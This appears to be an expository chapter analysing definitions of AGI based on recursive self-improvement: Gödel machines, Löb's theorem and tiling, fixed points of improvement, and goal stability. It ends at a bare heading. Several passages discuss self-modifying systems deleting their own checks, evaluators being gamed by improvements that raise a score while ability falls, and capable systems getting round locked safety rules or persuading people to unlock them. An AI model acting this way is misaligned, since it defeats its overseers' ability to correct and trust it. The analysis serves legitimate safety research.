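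The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky moved self-improvement to the start of the process with the idea of a *seed AI*. LessWrong, a forum he founded, describes this as an AI designed to gain intelligence mainly through *recursive self-improvement*, meaning improvement that also makes a system better at improving itself. A seed AI could begin far below human level and never get much further, so the term describes a route to AGI rather than AGI itself. Yudkowsky predicted that the process would "either flatline or blow up". If each improvement makes possible another 0.9 times as large, the total gain never exceeds ten times the first one, but with a factor of 1.1 it passes a thousand times the first gain after 49 rounds. The economist Robin Hanson expected improvements to accumulate slowly instead.

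Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three levels at which software can change itself. In *self-modification*, the lowest level, a program changes its code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. In *weak self-improvement*, a program tunes itself but keeps much the same algorithm, and the gains soon shrink. For example, a program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20 percent faster on the first pass over its own code, 3 percent faster on the second and no faster after a few more. In *strong*, or recursive, *self-improvement*, each version is better than the last at producing its successor, and the system may replace its whole algorithm several times. Inventing a faster kind of memory counts as improvement, but buying more memory doesn't. In 2015 Yampolskiy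 knew of no working example of strong self-improvement.

None of these levels requires breadth. The top level defines AGI only if we also assume that a system able to keep improving itself is generally intelligent, or will become so. The definition also needs an evaluator to judge each new version. Yampolskiy points out that a change to general-purpose software may improve it in one area and make it worse in another, so it is hard to say whether the new version is better overall.

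### How the machine works

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) defines a *Gödel machine* as a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The machine has a single life of T time steps. Its initial program has two parts that share the computer's time. The *solver* deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The *proof searcher* looks for useful rewrites. It reasons from axioms that the designer supplies, which cover:

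- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the computer's memory and what it costs to run
- the text of the initial program, which can contain a complete description of itself, just as some programs can print their own code
- the environment, for instance a set of probability distributions that might govern what it sends back
- the utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until step T
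- the ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and logic.

The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, because going through all possible proofs in order of length would take far too long. It gives each program a share of the time that depends on the program's length, and it doubles the total time every round. If a program with a share of 1/1,024 needs 1,000 steps to finish its proof, it gets enough time in the round of about a million steps, so the whole search takes a few million steps. These programs can add only three kinds of line to a proof: axioms, statements that follow from earlier lines, and records of what the computer's memory currently contains.

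Alongside each proof, the searcher keeps a candidate rewrite. It is looking for a proof of the *target theorem*:

u(switch to the rewrite at time t) > u(don't switch at time t)

Here *u* is the expected utility. When a proof ends in such a theorem, a built-in routine checks that time t has not passed, waits until t, and hands control to the new code. Except for a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock, the new code can overwrite everything, including the solver, the proof searcher and the built-in routine itself.

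The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, not calculate either one, and this can be easy. Schmidhuber imagines an environment that gives a reward for each press of a lever. The initial solver is a time-limited version of AIXI, which spends an enormous amount of time preparing before it acts. A short proof shows that the machine would earn more by abandoning the preparation and pressing the lever.

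### In what sense a switch is optimal

Schmidhuber proves that every switch the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. The proof is short because the "don't switch" option in the target theorem already includes everything the unmodified machine might find later.

Suppose a machine earns 10 points an hour and has 1,000 hours left. It finds a rewrite that would earn 12 points an hour but delete the proof searcher. If kept running, the searcher would find a rewrite that earns 15 points an hour after another 100 hours. Switching now would earn 12,000 points in total and waiting would earn 14,500, so the target theorem is false for this rewrite. Another rewrite also earns 12 points an hour but keeps the searcher running at the same speed. Switching to it would earn 14,700 points in total,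 so the theorem is true for that rewrite.

Optimality therefore depends on the searcher the machine already has. If that searcher would never find the 15-point rewrite, waiting is worth only 10,000 points, and the rewrite that deletes the searcher becomes optimal in Schmidhuber's sense. A machine with a better searcher would have earned more.

The Gödel machine's optimality is also relative to its utility function and axioms. The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent (free of contradictions), but the guarantee is only reliable if they are also true. If the axioms describe memory that never fails, the machine can validly prove that it should delete its error checks to save time, and then lose all its data when a memory chip fails. An observation that contradicts an axiom is even worse, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including the claim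 that a ruinous rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber suggests describing both the hardware and the environment with probabilities, which avoids some of these contradictions. The machine can then adapt to any change that its axioms treat as possible.

The target theorem also removes the need for separate levels of improvement. Normally, one program learns a task, a second adjusts how the first learns, a third would have to adjust the second, and so on, with people in charge of the highest level. In a Gödel machine, these are all parts of the same modifiable program. A rewrite that changes how the machine searches for rewrites has to pass the same test as one that changes how it acts in its environment, and the test takes into account all the later rewrites that the change makes possible. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the "meta-levels" into one.

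### Improvements without a proof

Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some rewrites may therefore be useful even though the machine can't prove that they are, and Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves any target theorem. Time is probably a bigger problem in practice, since finding a proof can take longer than the machine's lifetime.

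Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite can't be proved useful, people can't do much about it either. But people often adopt improvements without proof. For example, engineers switch to a new way of training neural networks because it did better in trials, without proving that it will do better on the next task. A Gödel machine could also use trials, by proving that the new method has the higher expected reward given their results. That proof would need axioms that assign usable probabilities to the environments the machine might be in, and nobody knows how to write such axioms for a hospital or a software company.

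Small rewrites should be easier to justify. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that setting off now is at least as good as staying at home, and plan the details later. For this example, he relaxes the target theorem from "greater than" to "at least as great as".

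The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a coding agent that edits its own code, replaces proof with tests by running each modified version on programming benchmarks. This makes self-improvement practical, but the tests don't account for later rewrites, as the target theorem does. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much it can improve itself further. A version that scores 40 percent might have better descendants than one that scores 50 percent, and a method that always develops the highest scorer would miss them.

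Testing is now the usual approach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-authored, reports that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. Some retrain their underlying AI model on experience they have generated. Others leave the model unchanged and edit what surrounds it, such as its instructions, memory and tools. Most evaluate the result using metrics or a judge, which may be another AI model.

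### Löb's theorem and the tiling problem

Relying on proof creates a deeper problem when a machine has to approve a successor that will itself rely on proofs. It would help if a formal system T could prove that everything it proves is true, but no T strong enough for arithmetic can do this. By *Löb's theorem*, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove.

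To see why, let φ be "0 = 1" and suppose that T does prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then 0 = 1". T can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical.
2. From these two facts, T proves 0 = 1.
3. Because T's proofs of 0 = 1 are reliable, 0 = 1.
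4. So if T proves L, then 0 = 1. But this is L, and T has just proved it.
5. Since T proves L, step 4 gives 0 = 1.

The same argument works for any φ, so a system that trusts all its own proofs can prove anything.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked out what this means for agents that build other agents. An agent *tiles*, in their terms, if it approves similar successors, which approve similar successors in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. For example, a program might control a dam and open the gates only after proving in T that this won't flood the valley. If it considers building a faster program that follows the same rule, it can prove that the new program will open the gates only if T proves that doing so is safe. But to approve the new program, it has to prove that the gates will open only if doing so *is* safe, and Löb's theorem blocks that step. The old program can't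 avoid the problem by checking every proof in advance, because it doesn't know what its faster successor will discover, which is much of the reason to build one.

Schmidhuber answers a related worry, that later rewrites might undo the benefits of the first, by pointing out that the target theorem already takes them into account. This is a good answer for any switch the machine makes, but accounting for later rewrites also makes the theorem harder to prove. If a rewrite speeds up the solver and leaves all later switches the same, the machine can compare the two versions without proving that any of those switches is worthwhile. If the rewrite installs a different proof searcher, later switches may differ, and the machine has to prove that they will be worthwhile. Often the only available evidence is that its successor will have proved them worthwhile. Löb's theorem therefore blocks the obvious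 proof for many of the most interesting improvements, though it doesn't stop a Gödel machine from improving.

One of several partial remedies is for a parent to use stronger axioms than its child. If T+1 is T with an added axiom that T's proofs are reliable, a parent using T+1 can approve a child that uses T. But each generation has one fewer added axiom than the last, so a line that starts at T+10 runs out after ten generations.

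Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the line of successors, both with odd side effects. The first uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which trusts the next under a condition that always holds, though the system can't prove that it always does. A system in this sequence wrongly concludes that standard set theory contains a contradiction. The second adds an unknown number *k* to the axioms. Each generation trusts the next as long as *k* is above zero, and *k* falls by one each time. Someone outside the system can make *k* as large as they like, but it is unclear what an agent would take *k* to mean.

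An agent that simply assumes its successors are trustworthy can also go wrong. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a *procrastination paradox*, in which an agent puts off an important task forever because each day it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the task gets done. The paper also shows that some proof-based agents can tile if they can prove certain basic facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) identifies one kind of environment that meets this condition, a network of causes and effects with a particular structure.

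A newer approach uses probabilities, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that choose whichever action they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that its reward depends only on its outward behaviour, not on the program that produces it. Another, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable", is that its separate decisions never work against each other. The results also concern stability rather than self-improvement. An agent with no reason to change itself keeps its existing properties, which is useful for safety, but a self-improving agent must be able to recognise when a change would be better.

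### The Knight-Darwin argument

The requirement that a parent have stronger axioms than its child closely resembles a theorem about AGIs that create other AGIs. Charles Darwin believed that no species can fertilise itself for ever without an occasional cross between two individuals, a principle known as the Knight-Darwin law. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) argues that something similar holds for idealised AGIs.

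These AGIs are *truthful*, meaning that everything they know is true. They also know every logical consequence of what they know. The theorem applies if a parent knows its child's code and knows that the child is truthful. Alexander assumes that an AGI that creates another without help will know the new AGI's code.

He measures an AGI's intelligence with *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. He uses them to assign levels to a family of programs that print other programs. A program that stops without printing anything has level 0. One that prints only that program has level 1, and one that prints only the level-1 program has level 2. A program that runs forever and prints one program from every finite level has level ω, the first infinite ordinal. One that prints only the level-ω program has level ω + 1. In general, a program belongs to the family if every program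 it prints does, and its level is the smallest ordinal above all of theirs. An AGI's intelligence is the smallest ordinal above the levels of all the programs it *knows* belong to the family.

A parent always scores higher than its child on this measure. The parent can write a program P that prints every program the child would list if told to name members of the family forever. Because the parent knows the child is truthful, it knows that everything P prints belongs to the family, and therefore that P does too. P's level equals the child's intelligence, and the parent's intelligence must be higher than P's level. Alexander notes that the parent only needs to paste the child's code into P, not run it.

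Ordinals can't decrease forever. An AGI at ω has infinitely many levels below it, but its child must be at one of them, say a million, after which there can be at most a million more generations. Every line of AGIs that meet the assumptions and each create a child alone therefore ends. The same reasoning applies to an AGI that rewrites itself, if it knows the new version's code beforehand and knows that the new version will be truthful.

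Alexander describes how a child AGI can score higher than both its parents. Each parent writes half of the child's code and keeps that half secret from the other, so neither knows the whole. But if one AGI created both parents and can work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child still scores below that AGI. Copying itself doesn't let an AGI avoid the theorem's assumptions either. An AGI that knows its own code can print a copy, but it can't know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself, which a version of Gödel's theorem rules out.

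An obvious objection is that the ordinals don't measure intelligence. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) says that the measure depends on what an agent knows, not what it does, so it would apply equally to an agent that only lists theorems in an empty room. He nevertheless took the result as evidence against an intelligence explosion. In the later paper he grants that descendants might be faster and better at solving problems even as their mathematical knowledge declines, which would still allow most of what people mean by an intelligence explosion.

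Defenders of self-improvement would do better to challenge the assumption that the parent *knows* the child is truthful. This requires certainty that the child will never accept a falsehood, which no engineer has about any system of realistic complexity. The theorem doesn't apply to a parent that is only very confident, even if it wrote all of the child's code. A Gödel machine doesn't need this certainty either. It has to prove that a rewrite increases its expected utility, and a successor with a few false beliefs about infinite ordinals could still achieve higher utility.

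### What the designer has to supply

Until a Gödel machine proves its first target theorem, its behaviour depends entirely on the initial solver. If the solver acts at random and the machine never finds a proof, it acts at random for as long as it runs. The designer must also do much of the hard work before the machine starts, by writing the utility function and a true, detailed description of the hardware and environment.

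*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), from a project that also included Schmidhuber, takes a different approach. It adopts Wang's definition of intelligence and describes a system that starts from a small "seed" of code, then builds and revises models of itself and its surroundings as it gains experience. The prototype learned to take part in spoken dialogue with people by observing such dialogue. The designers set the system's mission and prevent it from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, because it might otherwise escape their constraints. A Gödel machine, by contrast, may change even its utility function if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one.

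A Gödel machine's freedom to rewrite its own code doesn't make it general. If the designer supplies the rules of chess, a probability distribution over opponents and a utility function that counts only wins, the machine can rewrite its chess strategy, its proof searcher and its way of choosing rewrites. Each rewrite can be globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, and the machine can meet his definition without learning any task other than chess. Schmidhuber's own examples include machines with a single job, such as finding a short route through a network or settling a conjecture about prime numbers as quickly as possible. He calls the design general because it works with any utility function someone can write down, but each machine starts with only one.

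The definition also doesn't guarantee that the machine will keep adapting. Schmidhuber notes that in the environment with the lever, the machine may find that it can get the most reward by deleting most of its software, including the proof searcher. This would be the right decision by its own utility function, but the machine would never improve again. A designer who wants a general machine has to build breadth into the utility function and the axioms. The Legg-Hutter score could provide that breadth, but then the axioms would have to specify a reference machine.

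## AGI as a fixed point of recursive improvement

A Gödel machine may arrive at a version of itself that it never rewrites again. One could try to define AGI as an endpoint of this kind. Take an *improvement operator* I, a function that turns a program into a modified program meant to be better, and apply it again and again to some starting program p₀:

p₀, I(p₀), I(I(p₀)), ...

If the sequence settles at a program p* that the operator returns unchanged, so that I(p*) = p*, the definition calls this fixed point the AGI. The definition is appealing because nobody has to list the abilities an AGI needs or choose a pass mark, since the process runs until there is nothing left to improve.

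Nobody seems to have published a definition of AGI as a fixed point of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Yampolskiy comes closest with "RSI convergence", which he offers as an intuition without proof. He suggests that all seed AIs that aim at superintelligence will end up with the same software, a practical relative of AIXI, however their designers built them. If intelligence has an upper limit, he reasons, they will all reach it and then shorten their code to gain speed until each finds the smallest program with that level of ability. He says this would fail if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs reach the limit, or if the systems are not general and specialise in different environments.

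The inference from speed to shortness is also doubtful, since short programs, such as one that plays chess by searching every possible game, are often slow. A bigger problem is that defining AGI as Yampolskiy's endpoint, the most intelligent software possible, would exclude a machine that does every human job well but could still be improved.

Yampolskiy also reports a definition by Mahoney under which self-improvement never ends. It requires an infinite sequence of programs in which each program outputs a better one, so a sequence that reaches a fixed point doesn't qualify. Mahoney proved that such a sequence gains very little information. Anyone who has the first program and *n* can reconstruct the *n*th by running the sequence, so a million rounds add only about 20 bits. That doesn't rule out large gains in ability, because a short program can take a very long time to find.

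Other authors use fixed points and stability for different purposes. *Alpay Algebra II* (2025) treats a system's identity, not its intelligence, as the state that an update rule leaves unchanged. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes when the feedback between AI and AI research starts to amplify itself, and places the change at a stability boundary rather than at any level of intelligence. Goertzel uses fixed points to study the goals of systems he already assumes are AGIs.

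"Fixed point" can therefore mean a program that refers to itself, a program that no further improvement changes, or a goal that survives self-modification. The definition of AGI requires the second meaning, but readers can easily mistake theorems about the other two for support.

### A program that refers to itself

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) starts from a puzzle that interested the mathematician John von Neumann in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have descendants at least as complex as they are. Von Neumann thought that above some minimum complexity, a machine could also build machines at least as complex as itself. His design for a self-reproducing machine had a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates the blueprint without interpreting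 it, and a controller that runs both. The blueprint describes these three parts but doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier supplies the new machine's blueprint.

A *quine*, a program that prints its own text, works the same way. In English, one could write:

Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the whole instruction. The words in quotation marks serve as both directions to follow and text to copy.

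The general result behind quines is the *recursion theorem*, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Let *f* be any computable function that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of a program. Then some program *e* behaves exactly like *f(e)*. To get a quine, let *f* turn each text *x* into a program that prints *x*. By the theorem, some program *e* behaves like the program that prints *e*, so *e* prints its own text.

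The proof is short:

1. For any program *u*, let d(u) be the program "run *u* on its own text, treat the result as a program, and run that". Writing d(u) down doesn't require running *u*.
2. Let *v* be a program that takes any *u* and computes f(d(u)).
3. Let *e* be d(v). When *e* runs, it runs *v* on its own text, which gives f(d(v)), and then runs the result. But d(v) is *e*, so *e* behaves like f(e).

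The existence of a fixed point is no sign of quality, because the proof does not require *f* to improve anything. If *f* replaces every program with one that always answers "I don't know", its fixed points are the programs that always give that answer. If *f* adds 1 to every answer a program gives, its fixed points are programs that never answer, because no number equals itself plus one. The theorem even rules out an operator that makes every program better, as judged by its behaviour, since any operator must leave some program exactly as good as it was.

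Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to build what they call an introspective self-improvement program. It has three parts:

- a *simulator*, which runs a program for at most T steps and records what happens
- an *evaluator*, which judges the record
- a *modifier*, which rewrites the program's text in the light of the verdict.

The time limit ensures that the simulator always finishes. Together, the three parts form a function *g* that takes the text of a program and returns a revised text. Zhang and colleagues apply the recursion theorem to *g* and get a program ω that behaves like g(ω). They describe ω as a program that simulates, evaluates and modifies itself.

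The equation, however, means that ω behaves like its own revised version, so the revision makes no difference to its behaviour. Suppose *g* adds a spell-checker to any program. The theorem, applied to *g*, gives a program whose behaviour stays the same when *g* adds the spell-checker, perhaps because the program never misspells anything. Zhang and colleagues instead want a program that outputs a copy of itself with a spell-checker added. The definitions in their appendix require this, since each program must output the text of its successor, which then runs in its place.

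The argument is easy to repair by applying the theorem to a different function, one that turns each text *x* into a program that prints g(x). The resulting *e* behaves like a program that prints g(e), so it prints its own revised text. But this program is usually the start of a sequence of different programs rather than a fixed point of improvement, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the sequence gets better, gets worse or ever settles.

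Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts from an introspective program, a requirement they call the *introspection threshold*. They don't claim that a system above the threshold will improve. They present two theorems intended to support the conjecture.

According to the paper's completeness theorem, an introspective program can reach any source code in finitely many steps. In the proof, the modifier goes through all possible texts, storing each one as inert data, until it has stored the target, which a last step outputs. The evaluator accepts every step, so the reachable programs include useless ones. The theorem is false as stated, because under the paper's definitions a program's own modifier and evaluator determine every step. If its modifier always returns the text unchanged, the program never changes. The proof only works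 if someone can swap in a different modifier first.

The other theorem proves the opposite direction. If a system can rewrite any part of its own code in any way, and has no outside source for that code, it must contain a complete description of itself. The reasoning is that such a system can also make an edit that changes nothing, which amounts to outputting all of its code. But a system could improve for a long time without being able to rewrite every part of itself. It could also read its code from a file, as coding agents do. Zhang and colleagues exclude reading code from a file because they think it leaves the system dependent on outside support. They may be right that this makes the system less autonomous, but it's hard to see why keeping its code on a disk would stop the system from improving it.

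They also conclude that nobody has shown a language model to be above the threshold. One study they cite found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour, while another, covering 21 models, found no such advantage. Both studies are about self-knowledge, and its link to sustained improvement is still a conjecture.

Self-reference also limits how reliably improvements can be judged. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) adapts the halting-problem argument to show that an evaluator that always reaches a verdict on whether a program *q* is better than a program *p* must be wrong about some pairs. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 otherwise, and that *p* scores 0. The recursion theorem provides a *q* that runs the evaluator on *p* and *q*, then outputs 0 if the evaluator accepts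 *q* and 1 if it rejects *q*. The evaluator has therefore either accepted a program that is no better or rejected a real improvement. A randomized evaluator also fails if it must be right with probability at least two-thirds on every pair.

A time limit helps. If the evaluator counts only what a program does within T steps, and takes more than T steps to run, a program that tries to run the evaluator first will run out of time and score 0. If the number of candidates is also limited, an operator can reliably find any improvement among them. However, the operator is then improving the time-limited score, which may not be the score anyone cares about.

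### A program that no further improvement changes

Suppose there are only four programs, in this order: a chess champion, a chess beginner, a slow learner and an all-rounder. The evaluator averages each program's scores on chess, writing letters, keeping accounts and planning routes. The operator can make only small edits, so it compares a program with its immediate neighbours in the list and returns whichever has the highest average.

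| Program | Chess | Each other task | Average | The operator returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 | Chess champion |
| Chess beginner | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | Chess champion |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | All-rounder |
| All-rounder | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | All-rounder |

The operator has two fixed points, the chess champion, which is narrow, and the all-rounder, which is broadly competent. A developer who starts with the slow learner gets the all-rounder after one step, but one who starts with the chess beginner gets the champion and can go no further, because every route from the champion to the all-rounder passes through programs with lower averages. A definition that counts any fixed point of improvement as an AGI therefore counts the chess champion as one.

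An operator that could compare all four programs at once would solve this problem, because it would return the all-rounder from any starting point. But if the evaluator counted only chess, the same operator would always return the champion. The endpoint is therefore only as general as the evaluator. Yampolskiy mentions a real example, checkers, which researchers have solved completely. A program that plays checkers perfectly cannot improve at the game, so it is a fixed point of any operator that evaluates only checkers results and leaves a perfect player unchanged.

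A badly chosen evaluator can even lead to an endpoint worse than the start. Moser and colleagues construct a case in which every accepted change raises the score under a time limit but lowers the true score. The original program solves all six tasks, but too slowly to get credit for any. The next version solves one quickly and four slowly, and fails one. The version after that solves two quickly and two slowly, and fails two. The last solves three quickly and fails the other three. The timed score has risen from 0 to 3, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from six to three. If the operator produces no further changes, the process settles there. The example involves no self-reference or deception. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically retesting with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

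Some programs are trivial fixed points. In recursive self-improvement the program does the improving, so I(*p*) is whatever *p* produces when it works on its own code. A pocket calculator can't work on its own code, so it stays the same and is a fixed point. Using an outside operator that works on every program would rule out this example, but which programs are fixed points would then depend on how good the operator is. If the operator can only correct spelling mistakes in comments, every program without such mistakes is a fixed point.

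In present-day systems, the point at which improvement stops depends partly on what the operator may change. Some of the agents that Ren and colleagues survey edit only the scaffolding around a frozen model, such as its instructions and tools. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) analyses coding agents of this kind. If the frozen model limits quality, the agent eventually levels off, and rewriting the scaffolding alone can't take it past that limit. Such an agent might look finished even though retraining the model could start it improving again. The result assumes that quality has a maximum, which the paper identifies as its most doubtful assumption because an open-ended goal may not have one.

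An agent's scores can level off without the agent ever reaching a fixed point. An agent that scores 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, closing half the remaining gap to 1 each time, keeps improving forever. An operator that accepts ties could also alternate forever between two equally good programs.

The model of self-improvement in Wenyi Wang's *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) does converge. It consists of a finite set of programs, each of which generates other programs with fixed probabilities. If the current program generates a better one, the better one replaces it. Wang scores each program by the expected number of steps from it to a single best program, so lower scores are better.

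In an example with four programs, the best one scores 0. The second generates the best program three times in four, so it scores 4/3. The third generates all four programs equally often, so only half of its attempts produce a better program, and it scores 8/3. The fourth can reach the best program only through the second and scores about 3.06. The best program generates one of the others 3 percent of the time, but the procedure never accepts them, so it stays at the best program after reaching it.

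Wang proved that one can always construct a score that is consistent in this way and ranks programs by the number of steps the procedure will actually take from them. In simulations with about a million randomly generated programs, all 100 runs reached the best program. The expected number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the number of programs added roughly the same number of steps.

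This score would remove the trap in the chess example. With the all-rounder as the target and one step per edit, the slow learner scores 1, the beginner 2 and the champion 3, so every program moves towards the all-rounder. But the score ranks the beginner above the champion only because someone already knows where the all-rounder is. Wenyi Wang acknowledges that calculating the score takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. The model also takes the best program as given, so if the chess champion were the target, the procedure would converge on the champion just as reliably.

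### A goal that survives self-modification

Someone who builds a self-modifying system may care less about where its abilities settle than about whether it will still want the same things. Goertzel's work on this question relies on the *contraction theorem*. It applies to a function F on a space where one can measure the distance between any two points, and which has no gaps that a converging sequence could fall into. If there is a factor *c* below 1 such that

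distance(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × distance(x, y)

for all *x* and *y*, then F has exactly one fixed point, and applying F repeatedly leads to it from anywhere.

Suppose a system's goal is a single number from 0 to 10, the weight it gives to caution over speed, and a system with weight x builds a successor with weight F(x) = 0.5x + 3. The contraction factor is 0.5 and the fixed point is 6. A system that starts at 0 has successors at 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625. One that starts at 10 has successors at 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.25. The distance between the two sequences halves every generation, shrinking from 10 to about 0.01 after ten generations.

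The goals become stable, but they are no longer the goals the designers chose. The final goal doesn't depend on the initial one, so a reckless system and a very cautious one end up with the same goal. The theorem does give designers a limit on the total change, which is at most the first change divided by 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.5, if the first successor differs from the original by 0.01, no later one will differ from the original by more than 0.02. With *c* = 0.99, the limit is a hundred times the first change.

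The simplest form of Goertzel's argument uses a function that turns a goal G into the goal "create an AGI that can work out how to achieve G with the available resources". He assumes that a moderate change in G requires a smaller change in the AGI, because general systems are good at generalising. If so, the function is a contraction and has a fixed point, G*, which is the goal of creating an AGI that can achieve G*. This goal is rather empty, as each system would exist only to build a system with the same purpose. Goertzel therefore adds a second, constant goal that every generation must also be able to achieve.

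Whether the assumption holds depends on how one measures distance. Suppose a general system keeps its goal as a ten-word instruction inside a million words of code. Replacing the instruction changes ten words of both the goal and the system, so measured in words, the factor is 1 and the theorem doesn't apply. Measured in percentages, all of the goal changes but only a thousandth of a percent of the system does, so the factor is far below 1. The assumption looks even less plausible for specialised systems. Changing the goal from "deliver this parcel to Edinburgh by tomorrow" to "deliver this parcel to Edinburgh within two hours" is a small edit, but it could mean replacing a van with an aircraft.

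The argument also conflates systems with goals. It expects a contraction because a general system needs little alteration to take on a new goal, but the function maps goals to goals. Two systems can share a goal and differ greatly in ability, so even if the goals in a sequence converge, the systems that hold them could keep getting better or worse.

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) describes a system over a period of time as a probability distribution over its possible states, and self-modification as a function from one distribution to the next. A fixed point is a distribution that self-modification leaves unchanged. The system can keep changing from moment to moment while its overall pattern of behaviour stays the same.

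A *metagoal* is a goal about how a system's other goals may change. Some of Goertzel's metagoals are meant to keep the main goals stable, and for these he relies on the contraction theorem. Others let the goals evolve, but only gradually. In the more flexible versions, the metagoal can change gradually too, and so can the measure of what counts as gradual. He suggests that a system might combine the two approaches, letting its goals evolve in favourable conditions and keeping them stable when uncertainty is too high.

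For gradual evolution, Goertzel also uses theorems by Brouwer and Schauder, which don't require distances to shrink. Under Brouwer's theorem, any continuous function that maps a solid shape without dents, including its boundary, into itself has a fixed point. Schauder's theorem extends this to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. Neither theorem determines how many fixed points there are or guarantees that repeating the function leads to one. For example, a quarter turn of a disc about its centre leaves the centre fixed, but repeating it moves every other point round the centre forever.

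Goertzel notes that methods exist for finding a point that the function moves by less than some small amount. Such a point may be far from any fixed point. If the function turns the disc by a thousandth of a degree, every point barely moves, but after 180,000 turns every point except the centre is on the opposite side. Similarly, limiting the pace of goal change does not guarantee that the original goals are preserved, because small permitted steps can add up to a complete reversal.

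Researchers also disagree about where to put the safeguards. Goertzel thinks that making part of the software unchangeable won't work for a very capable system, which could find ways around the locked part or persuade people to unlock it. He wants the system itself to aim to manage its goals sensibly. Zhang and colleagues argue that a program could rewrite any safety rule in its own code, so a firm rule has to be enforced from outside. But their argument relies on the completeness theorem, so it has the same flaw. A program will keep its safety rule if its modifier never changes the rule or the parts that protect it.

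Like the definition that opened this section, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats self-modification as a computable function from programs to programs, but it reaches the opposite conclusion about fixed points. Gumbau Mezquita says a system is in *semantic stasis* once its behaviour stops changing, even if its code keeps changing. He proves that, for some such functions, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a safety property will survive the next modification. He concludes that only a system in stasis can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

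The theorem covers only functions that turn some safe programs into unsafe ones. It does not cover, for example, a function that can rewrite a program in any way but always adds a final filter that blocks one forbidden output. The system can keep changing forever, and anyone who knows the function can still be certain that the forbidden output will never appear. Gumbau Mezquita defines generality to include unrestricted self-modification, so a system that has stopped changing its code is not general by definition. Such a system might still adapt, because a program can keep learning from what it observes without changing its code.

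### What a workable definition would need

Anyone who still wants to define AGI as a fixed point of improvement would have to add several conditions:

- *Existence.* The recursion theorem guarantees that a computable operator leaves some program's behaviour unchanged, but that program may never answer anything. The definition needs a fixed point among programs that at least do something useful.
- *Uniqueness, or a rule of choice.* If there are several fixed points, the definition has to say which of them count. It could take the one with the highest score, or all those above some threshold, but a threshold is the kind of pass mark that the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.
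- *Reachability.* The operator has to get to the fixed point from a program that people can write, in a reasonable amount of time. Someone also has to recognise that it has arrived. No general procedure can tell whether two programs behave alike, and a long spell without improvement may only be a pause.
- *A broad evaluator.* Its tasks have to be varied enough that a chess champion doesn't come out on top.
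- *A stable environment.* If a city closes a bridge, the best route-planning program may no longer be the best, and the fixed point moves.

Once all these conditions are in place, the definition relies almost entirely on the broad evaluator to identify general systems. The all-rounder in the example is general because it scores 0.8 on four different tasks. If someone found an edit that raised each score to 0.85, the original all-rounder would no longer be a fixed point, but it would be just as general as before. Similarly, the operator's failure to improve the chess champion does not make the champion any broader.

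## Chojecki's scale: AGI by the rate of self-improvement

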